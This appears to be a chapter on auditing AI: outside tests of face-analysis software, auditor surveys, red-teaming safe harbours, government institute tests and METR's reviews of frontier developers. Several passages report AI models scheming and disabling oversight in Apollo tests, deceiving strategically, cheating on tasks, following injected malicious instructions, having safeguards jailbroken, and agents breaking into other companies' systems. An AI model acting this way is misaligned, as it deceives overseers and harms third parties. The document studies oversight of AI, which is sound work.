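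Neither law can show whether publicly appointed auditors would do better, because auditees choose their own auditors under both. The Gujarat experiment provides much stronger evidence on that question. There is also no good evidence that either law has reduced discrimination or online harm. Researchers don't know how biased New York's hiring tools were before 2023, and they have no similar group of unaudited platforms to compare with those audited under the DSA.

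There are also reasons to expect audits of advanced AI to be harder. An auditor of a hiring tool can look at thousands of past decisions and count how many women the employer interviewed. No such record exists for AI-assisted biological attacks, so an auditor would have to judge the risk from tests and safeguards.

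## Audits by outsiders and surveys of auditors

In New York and the EU, companies choose the auditors that the law makes them hire. Academics, journalists and campaigners often test AI products without being asked. A company can't fire these testers for a harsh report, but it can refuse to help them, ignore their findings or threaten to sue. Whether or not this work counts as auditing, it shows what people can discover without a company's cooperation and how companies respond. In surveys and interviews, auditors also describe what gets in their way.

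### A test of three face-analysis programs

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested all three products. Customers used the software by sending it pictures, so the researchers needed no special access.

Buolamwini and Gebru needed better photographs than the existing test sets provided. In two of those sets, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 per cent of one set. A program could misclassify all of those women and still be right more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the African and Nordic populations lie towards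 opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

Overall, the programs classified 88 to 94 per cent of the people correctly. But the error rate was at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and 20.8 to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. To check whether poor photographs from some countries had produced this gap, the researchers looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and showed people of many skin colours. The programs again did worst on darker-skinned women.

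### Companies the audit named and companies it did not

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, in a version of the paper that left out the companies' names. The version that named them became public in February 2018 and was covered in the New York Times. IBM released new software 66 days after the private notice, and Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

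| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.4% | 0.0% |

This is good evidence that the audit led the named companies to improve their software. They made the largest improvements for the group the audit had identified, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. The companies could also have fixed much of the problem earlier, since they needed only months to do it.

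The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody tested those two companies in 2017, so they might have started with higher error rates and improved just as much. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose them at random. They added Amazon because it was promoting its software to police forces, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so the publicity had reached at least one of the companies that audit did not name. After the first audit named IBM, its error rate was closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's.

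The comparison also cannot separate the effect of publicity from the other pressures on the named companies. Within a few months, each had a private warning, a deadline, bad press and two rivals in the same position. Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several competitors at once helped, because none of them would want to be the last to improve. That is plausible, but testing it would require naming some companies alone and others in groups.

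A company can also do well on a published test without fixing the wider problem. The companies did not have the researchers' photographs, but the first paper explained how to assemble a similar set. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate the outside researchers had found. It had counted only the answers to which its software assigned a confidence score of at least 99 per cent. Raji and colleagues report that the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy for every demographic group under a method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The claim did not address legal complaints about how Clearview had obtained people's photographs.

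### The government's own tests

NIST's account contradicts the claim by Raji and colleagues that the agency's facial recognition tests overlooked demographic differences until outsiders intervened. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, write that the broad effects of age and sex had been known since 2003, and that NIST had reported large differences by sex, age and race since 2017. Buolamwini and Gebru themselves cite a 2015 NIST report that found that software for guessing gender did worse on women's faces.

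The criticism is still partly fair. The 2015 report used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of the ten places it covered was in Africa or the Caribbean. NIST did not publish a full study of demographic differences until December 2019, and it announced that study as the first of its kind. Grother and colleagues list the outside audits among their reasons for the study.

The outside audits tested software that guesses a person's gender, whereas facial recognition compares two photographs and judges whether they show the same person. People often cited the audits as proof that facial recognition was biased, but nobody could conclude that from the results alone.

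NIST tested 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of 8 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border records. The main problem was false matches, in which the software mistakes one person for another. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred. With the better-quality immigration photographs, the rates were highest for people from East Asia and from East and West Africa, although some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. A few highly accurate algorithms for searching databases showed no detectable difference between groups.

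The two kinds of test complemented each other. Two researchers with 1,270 portraits drew attention to a problem and got three companies to respond within months. The government could then measure a related problem far more thoroughly, using photographs that no outsider could have obtained. An AI safety institute could likewise use its deeper access to follow up on outsiders' findings about language models.

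### Which audits lead to changes

Most audits by academics have less visible effects. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 that audited AI systems or discussed auditing. It also examined prominent work by journalists, campaigners, government bodies, law firms and consultants, and looked for any consequences. Academic authors mostly measured bias and seldom demanded a particular change. Only 14 per cent of the abstracts about specific products or models mentioned accountability.

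Birhane and colleagues conclude that journalists' audits had the greatest impact. Their examples come from two American news organisations, ProPublica and The Markup, which lack access and instead collect data from websites, obtain documents and ask volunteers to share what a platform shows them. Journalists' findings contributed to a legal settlement that stopped Facebook from using one of its tools to target housing advertisements. The findings also helped to end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities when allocating liver transplants.

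Campaigners and lawyers have had successes too. In Idaho, the ACLU won a court order against cuts to welfare payments that an algorithm had calculated for people with developmental disabilities. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, helped reverse the use of an algorithm to set British students' A-level grades. In both cases, the audit or lawsuit asked for a specific change, and somebody had the power to order it.

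Birhane and colleagues think a clear target and a clear demand matter more than who conducts the audit or when. They contrast such audits with one of HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants. HireVue commissioned the audit and set its scope, and critics found the result too general to support any particular demand. The company did not say it would stop analysing applicants' faces until a campaign group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

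The evidence for ranking journalists above academics is weaker than the evidence for the individual cases. The researchers searched conferences systematically for academic papers but picked well-known examples from other fields, and an investigation is more likely to be well known if it changed something. A fair comparison would include the journalists' investigations that companies ignored. Consultants may also have more influence than the review could detect, because their reports are often confidential.

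### What auditors say they lack

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits or was relevant to them. They interviewed leading figures in the field and sent a survey to contacts at all the organisations. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit. Many of the others were researchers or advocates, and very few respondents were regulators.

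The auditors ranked companies' reluctance to have an audit at all, and the cost, as the two biggest barriers. Several interviewees blamed legal caution. A company that discovers discrimination in its software may have to fix it, and could find the audit used against it in court, so its lawyers may prefer not to look. When an audit did go ahead, auditors often lacked things they needed:

| Unmet need | Share of 43 auditors |
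|---|---|
| A commitment to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
| Power to require changes before release | 53% |
| Reports of harm after release | 42% |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| Freedom to publish a report | 37% |
| Technical inputs to the system | 35% |

More of the surveyed auditors lacked influence over what happened after the audit than lacked access to the system, and 80 per cent had recommended changes that the company did not make. An AI law that guaranteed auditors full access but did not require companies to respond to their findings would not address the most common complaint.

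None of the companies' internal auditors said they lacked necessary data or technical access, compared with 58 per cent of contractors and half of the auditors with no contract. This fits the idea that internal auditors usually have the best access, but the groups were tiny. Only 11 respondents were auditors without a contract, so one different answer would have changed that group's figure by at least nine percentage points.

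Only 7 per cent of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, and one company's head of internal audit told the researchers that there were "literally no standards". Of those who took the survey, 95 per cent wanted the law to require audits, though some wanted audits of every AI system and others only of high-stakes ones. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether the law should define an audit precisely. Critics of a precise definition feared that it would be too narrow, and supporters feared that without one companies would call any cursory check an audit.

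The researchers recommend six measures:

1. The law should require independent audits against clear standards.
2. People should know when an algorithm makes decisions about them.
3. Companies should have to disclose the main findings of audits.
4. Audits should consider harm that has already happened, with a standard way to report it.
5. Auditors should involve the people whom the system is most likely to harm.
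6. Somebody should formally evaluate auditors, and perhaps accredit them.

Respondents ranked accreditation among their lowest priorities, although most proposals for private verification of advanced AI depend on it. Accreditation could become a formality, or it could exclude journalists and campaigners who have exposed serious problems. A government could avoid excluding them by requiring accreditation only for audits that the law demands and leaving everyone else free to test.

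A lack of testing software does not seem to be the main obstacle for auditors. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 tools for AI audits, including programs, checklists and databases, and interviewed 35 people who conduct audits or build tools for them. Many of the tools help auditors evaluate a system or manage standards, but far fewer help them discover the harm a system is doing, explain their results or press for changes. The interviewees often adapted existing tools or built their own, and had trouble getting good data that the audited company had not compromised.

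These three studies all find problems with access, standards and what happens after an audit. They don't independently confirm each other, because Raji is an author of all three and the two from 2024 have the same five authors. A separate team interviewed New York's bias auditors and found similar problems with data and vague rules, which makes the findings about access and standards more credible.

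### Legal protection for outside testers

Someone who tests a product without a contract may also break the company's terms of service. A journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* said the biggest barrier was probably legal, because American anti-hacking law might make it a crime to collect data in breach of a website's terms. A federal court ruled in 2020 that research into discrimination by algorithms did not violate that law, but the journalist still worried about prosecution.

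A company may also close a researcher's account before she has finished testing its chatbot for dangerous behaviour. To find out whether the chatbot will explain how to make a poison, for example, she has to ask it, and the company's monitoring software may be unable to distinguish her from someone who intends to poison people.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments to researchers who evaluate or red-team (adversarially test) their systems. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close researchers' accounts for such research. The legal protection would cover only people who follow established practices for reporting security flaws.

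One objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. The reporting condition partly addresses this, since a criminal is unlikely to tell the company what he found. But the company learns who has reported a flaw only after the test, when someone seeking instructions for a weapon might already have them. A university or an AI safety institute could vouch for testers in advance, at least for the most dangerous subjects, and developers could keep their normal restrictions for everyone else.

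When the proposal appeared, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the company not have sole discretion over this. They are right, because otherwise a researcher would depend on the goodwill of the company her findings had embarrassed.

The reporting practices come from computer security, where they are called coordinated disclosure. A researcher documents a flaw, tells the company privately and gives it time to respond before publishing. The company's response is then published with the findings. The audit of face-analysis software followed much the same steps, which gave the companies a chance to act but made it hard for them to suppress the results.

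Disclosing flaws in AI models may need wider coordination, because several companies' models can share the same flaw. Suppose a researcher finds a way of wording requests that gets one company's model to help with a cyberattack, and the same wording works on three rival models. If she tells only the first company and then publishes, she leaves the other three models open to misuse. If she waits until all four companies have fixed the flaw, the slowest one controls when the public finds out. A public body could receive such reports, warn every affected developer and set a common deadline. It could also repeat the test, which would help when a company disputed the finding.

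Safe harbours would make outside testing less risky for testers, but would not give them access to the model's internals or to versions the developer has kept in-house. Outsiders usually cannot test a product until it is on sale. That delay is tolerable for a biased hiring tool, which the company can correct, but much less so for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, so outside tests cannot replace audits before release.

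### Who answers and what gets published

The people who answered these surveys chose to do so. An auditor whose client had just ignored her report might be especially keen to reply, which would exaggerate the obstacles. Auditors bound by confidentiality agreements might not reply, which could hide some of the worst cases. Even if the 43 auditors who described their unmet needs had been a random sample, the true share of auditors without a commitment to fix problems could plausibly be between about 51 and 79 per cent.

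The samples are also narrow. Of the 152 people surveyed, 124 were in the United States, the UK or the EU, and only one each was in Africa, Asia and South America. Ojewale and colleagues found interviewees through their own professional networks, and about a quarter of the interviewees took part in a single group interview at a government agency. The survey came out before ChatGPT, and its auditors had mostly examined things like hiring tools, social media and credit. Today's evaluators of frontier models may face different obstacles, particularly since some work closely with developers.

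Published audits have a different bias. Newspapers are unlikely to run a story about an algorithm that works properly, and academics may struggle to publish such a finding. Suppose outsiders test 50 products, find serious faults in ten and publish only those ten audits. Every published audit would describe a failure, although 80 per cent of the products had passed. In New York the bias probably runs the other way, because employers can withhold audits that make them look bad. So neither set of audits can show how often AI products fail. If testers had to register each outside audit before starting it, readers could see how many found nothing, but a public register would also warn companies that a test was coming.

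## Records of assessments of advanced AI by government institutes and private evaluators

Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments of frontier AI use only public products and public information. In fewer cases, developers have given government institutes or private evaluators more access. These cases are the closest thing to a record of frontier AI audits, although many are, strictly speaking, closer to evaluations than to audits.

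### The British and American institutes

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It began with £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. In 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the American institute, which became CAISI in June 2025.

Both institutes depend on developers' consent. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. She notes that the agreements are voluntary, that CAISI concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that it describes itself as the industry's main contact in government. She thinks its tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence.

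In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint test of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a month after Anthropic had released it. The American testers bypassed its safeguards in most of their attempts. Other tests led to fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company also received more than a dozen reports from the British institute about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

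In December 2025 the British institute reported that its testers had broken the safeguards of every system they had tried, though this was becoming harder. Breaking one model's safeguards took more than seven hours of expert work, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. This is useful evidence about the industry, but the institute did not name the two models, so a customer could not use it to choose between them.

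CAISI was more specific about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had no agreement with it. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's help and could not lose access by criticising it. An American agency may also find it easier to criticise a Chinese company than a domestic one.

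None of these published findings is known to have delayed or stopped a release. The best-documented long delay of 2026 seems to have been a company's own decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company had its powerful Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. His statement, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, does not mention any government test.

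The institutes' staffing also looks low compared with the hundreds of public auditors that Stein and colleagues estimated a country the size of the United States might need. If all of the British institute's technical staff in 2025 had been auditing, they would have reached the bottom of that range, but many do research. CAISI probably fell further short. If one employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the $10 million it had in 2024 would have paid for 40 people and left nothing for computing power.

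### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

The clearest case of an outside evaluator advising against a release comes from Apollo Research, a private organisation in London. Apollo specialises in studying "scheming", in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. In December 2024 it reported that several models, including OpenAI's o1, sometimes tried to disable oversight when a test gave them a strong goal and then showed them that their overseers wanted something else.

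In 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that this version deceived people strategically more often than any model Apollo had previously studied, and advised Anthropic not to release it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic published this advice alongside the finished model that May. It said its own staff had seen similar problems in early versions and that further training had largely fixed them.

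Apollo, an outside evaluator, advised against releasing an early version of the model, and the public received a different version. But Anthropic was still training the model and had noticed the problems itself, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo's advice. Apollo's published findings are about the early version, so they can't confirm that the final one was safe.

### METR's move from models to companies

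METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has the longest published record of any private evaluator. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Its early work for developers was informal, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it stressed that it did not yet have formal arrangements with guaranteed access.

METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's GPT-5 shows why access to more than a model's answers is useful. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote out before answering, and concluded that sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was unlikely. In the same review, METR found that the model had cheated on many tasks. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to reveal anything that might make the results misleading,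 but METR had to take the answers largely on trust.

METR's test of GPT-5 left little time for changes before release. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, according to a comment on the work by Sato, a METR staff member. OpenAI released the model six days later.

From October 2025, METR also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's claim that two Claude models posed very little risk of carrying out harmful actions by themselves. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

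METR then assessed several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the agents they used internally. METR asked what harm the agents could do, why they might attempt it and whether they would have the chance. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that broader access let it state an upper limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier work. In that report, METR argues for repeating such assessments at intervals instead of examining each model when it is released. A check at release would come too late to catch any damage a model did inside the company beforehand.

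METR's *Updates* page lists ten assessments and reviews since October 2025, and METR has published others separately. The most informative of them all are:

| Published | What METR examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5, before release | Deliberate underperformance unlikely; frequent cheating |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low risk, but weak support for several of the company's claims |
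| May 2026 | Anthropic's February report on automated research | Evidence did not adequately support the claim of very low risk |
| May 2026 | Agents used inside four companies | An upper limit on the risk at the time |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | No reliable measure of how long it could work alone |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's August report on misalignment | Low risk, but inadequate evidence |
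| November 2026 | Research acceleration at Anthropic | Progress about twice as fast as before |

METR's two criticisms in spring 2026 were more about the quality of Anthropic's argument than the danger of its models. In March, METR (2026) agreed with the company's conclusion but found fault with some of the steps in its argument. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not made its case. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public versions of both reports, so the reviews seem to have had some effect on what the company published.

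An evaluator with good access can still lack a test that works. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR wanted to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete alone, but could not get a usable answer.

### Agreement that misalignment risk was low

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report mainly covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2.

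Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. The company argues that its models probably can't do much harm in secret, and that a severe misalignment affecting everything they do is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in certain situations, but argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks and behave better as a result.

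Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material omitted from the public version, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Because they checked the company's reasoning without doing a new investigation, their review alone would fall short of even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, which requires auditors to run their own tests.

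Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and on its efforts to train models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. That last doubt is the most serious, because reassuring test results are little evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably produce them too.

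An example with invented numbers shows why the reason for a low estimate matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is misaligned, is capable enough to cause one and gets past the company's monitoring. If the chances are 10 per cent, 1 per cent and 50 per cent, and each is independent of the others, the overall risk is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent.

If the next model is so much more capable that the second figure rises to 50 per cent, the risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5 per cent, even though alignment and monitoring are no worse. A judgement based on limited capability can therefore go out of date as soon as the company trains a better model, while one based on strong safeguards might last longer.

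Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing, and that they made small changes to wording and method after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. They had seen examples, missing from the public report, which suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. The public can't check their conclusion about monitoring against those examples, and has to trust that the reviewers interpreted them correctly.

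### Research acceleration at Anthropic

How long that judgement holds depends on how fast the models are improving, which METR studied next. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

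METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three recent ones, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. An outsider with access only to public products could not have made METR's estimate. The two figures are close given the uncertainty, so METR's extra access refined the company's estimate more than it contradicted it.

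METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI helping with the research, though this estimate was very uncertain. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees gave their answers little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. The index could also mislead, since it measures tasks that are easy to check.

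METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that had most influenced them. METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, in a text reprinted in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways and that its own staff disagreed about it. Another competent evaluator might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

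Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, because a full account of what speeds up AI research would probably speed it up elsewhere. But redacting the details for this reason leaves the company to decide which evidence about itself is too dangerous to share. A government institute could read the unredacted report and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, without revealing the evidence.

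In a second report published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

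Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's findings may have influenced the filing, but McCandlish had already said that the company would soon report where it stood.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations and accepts no money from AI companies, according to its website. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its first large grant, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of around $71 million.

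That sum would cover more than a hundred basic audits at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate. The comparison is rough because METR spends much of its money on research, but it suggests that philanthropy can pay for serious assessments of a handful of developers. Public money already supports private assessment too, since the British institute is among METR's funders and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

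Developers give METR extensive free use of their models. If a company withdrew this, a well-funded evaluator could pay for its public products, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased models without the company's consent. METR's finances protect it from the pressure over fees that Gujarat's auditors faced, but do less to protect it from the fear of losing access.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two new laws on AI auditors, has heard from evaluators who fear losing access to the companies they assess. Many of them also have contracts with those companies. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

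Personal ties are another possible source of bias. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. The conservative outlet The Blaze makes a similar complaint in more partisan terms in *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), which points out that METR grew out of a research centre led by a former housemate and colleague of Amodei's.

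Few people can do this work, and they tend to know each other, so a complete ban on such ties could leave nobody to hire. Disclosure is a weak remedy because readers can't tell how much a friendship affected a report. They would learn more if a second evaluator with different connections checked the same company. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking for something similar. The signatories want companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each one the same access as the companies' own safety staff and full control over what it writes.

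### Who decides what is published

METR's terms have varied from one assessment to the next. OpenAI withheld parts of the GPT-5 report, including details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato says that none of these omissions affected the conclusions. According to posts by METR (2026), each company in the four-company assessment received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. Anthropic could have stopped the October review. In November it could remove any non-public information, but METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing evidence mattered.

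That last right is valuable and places little burden on the developer. If redactions aren't marked, a reader can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing else or had to leave something out. A veto over publication is worse than redaction, because an evaluator barred from publishing may also be unable to tell anyone that a report existed. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work at Anthropic to have different terms.

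### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees speaking to them frankly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records of the incident. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the investigation.

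Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the evaluators. He says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", and he believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

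OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a spokesperson telling the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed the violations. The company added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but it has not published the details. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter and remained committed to outside evaluators.

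Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. An employee whose job is to brief evaluators could have shared something improperly, and a company could use a vague confidentiality rule to remove a critic. In either case, the dispute could discourage other staff, who don't know what their colleagues were dismissed for. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from METR. On 22 October METR published a test, conducted with Redwood Research, that found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents, so at that point METR could still publish critical findings while working with the company.

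An auditor who has to interview staff and compare their answers with official policy can't do this well if the staff think they might lose their jobs for answering honestly. A written agreement could reduce this problem by listing what employees may tell an evaluator and protecting them when they keep to it.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would also expand evaluators' access.

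Anthropic's first engagement of this kind was with METR, which would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which the company's models had broken into other organisations' systems. The study of research acceleration was separate and had begun earlier, but McCandlish described it as an example of why evaluators with more access are useful.

An embedded evaluator could follow decisions as a company makes them. She might notice, for example, that managers had shortened a test to meet a launch date, which someone who arrived later would have to reconstruct from records. But she would also have a closer relationship with the company, and in Short and Toffel's review of private auditors, a long relationship with a company was one of the conditions for leniency.

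Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff besides its leaders, too few to watch several large companies continuously. The objection about authority is even stronger, because a developer can end the access it pledged unless a law or binding contract prevents it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor and can be punished by the supervisor's agency.

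METR's November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote, count against the view that METR can't be a check at all. METR criticised Anthropic's public account shortly before the company's planned initial public offering. However, investors may welcome news that a company's products are improving twice as fast, so the headline finding is a poor test of METR's willingness to publish bad news. Its statement that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and its harsh criticism in October of the case on misalignment, are better evidence.

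### Public and private assessors compared

Judging by the published record, private evaluators have had deeper access to companies than government institutes have. METR has read confidential risk reports, interviewed researchers and seen results for models that nobody outside the companies had used. Published government tests mainly cover what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Governments have an advantage where a test needs secret knowledge, such as how a real weapons programme works, because their staff can get security clearances.

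Neither government institutes nor private evaluators have consistently published their findings soon enough. METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment appeared 67 days after Anthropic published the case, and by then METR had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The institutes' joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about four weeks after the model. Developers may have received the findings sooner, but customers had to decide without them whether to use the models.

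Private evaluators have also criticised named American developers more openly than government institutes have. METR has said publicly that a particular company's argument was inadequate, while much of what is known about the flaws that government testers found comes from the developers that fixed them. The difference may reflect what each publishes more than how candid each is, because officials could be blunt in private. A government could learn a great deal from private assessments, but people who rely on the models would learn little.

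These differences don't show that private bodies make better auditors. METR is unusual in refusing developers' money, and a firm that depended on their fees might behave differently. The institutes could also become less reticent if a law guaranteed them access and required them to publish.

### Assessments nobody hears about

Developers chose to take part in all the deeper assessments described here. A company that expects a bad result can decline, offer less access or wait until it has fixed the problem. The four companies in METR's assessment of internal agents were all large and American, and their results may not hold for developers that did not take part.

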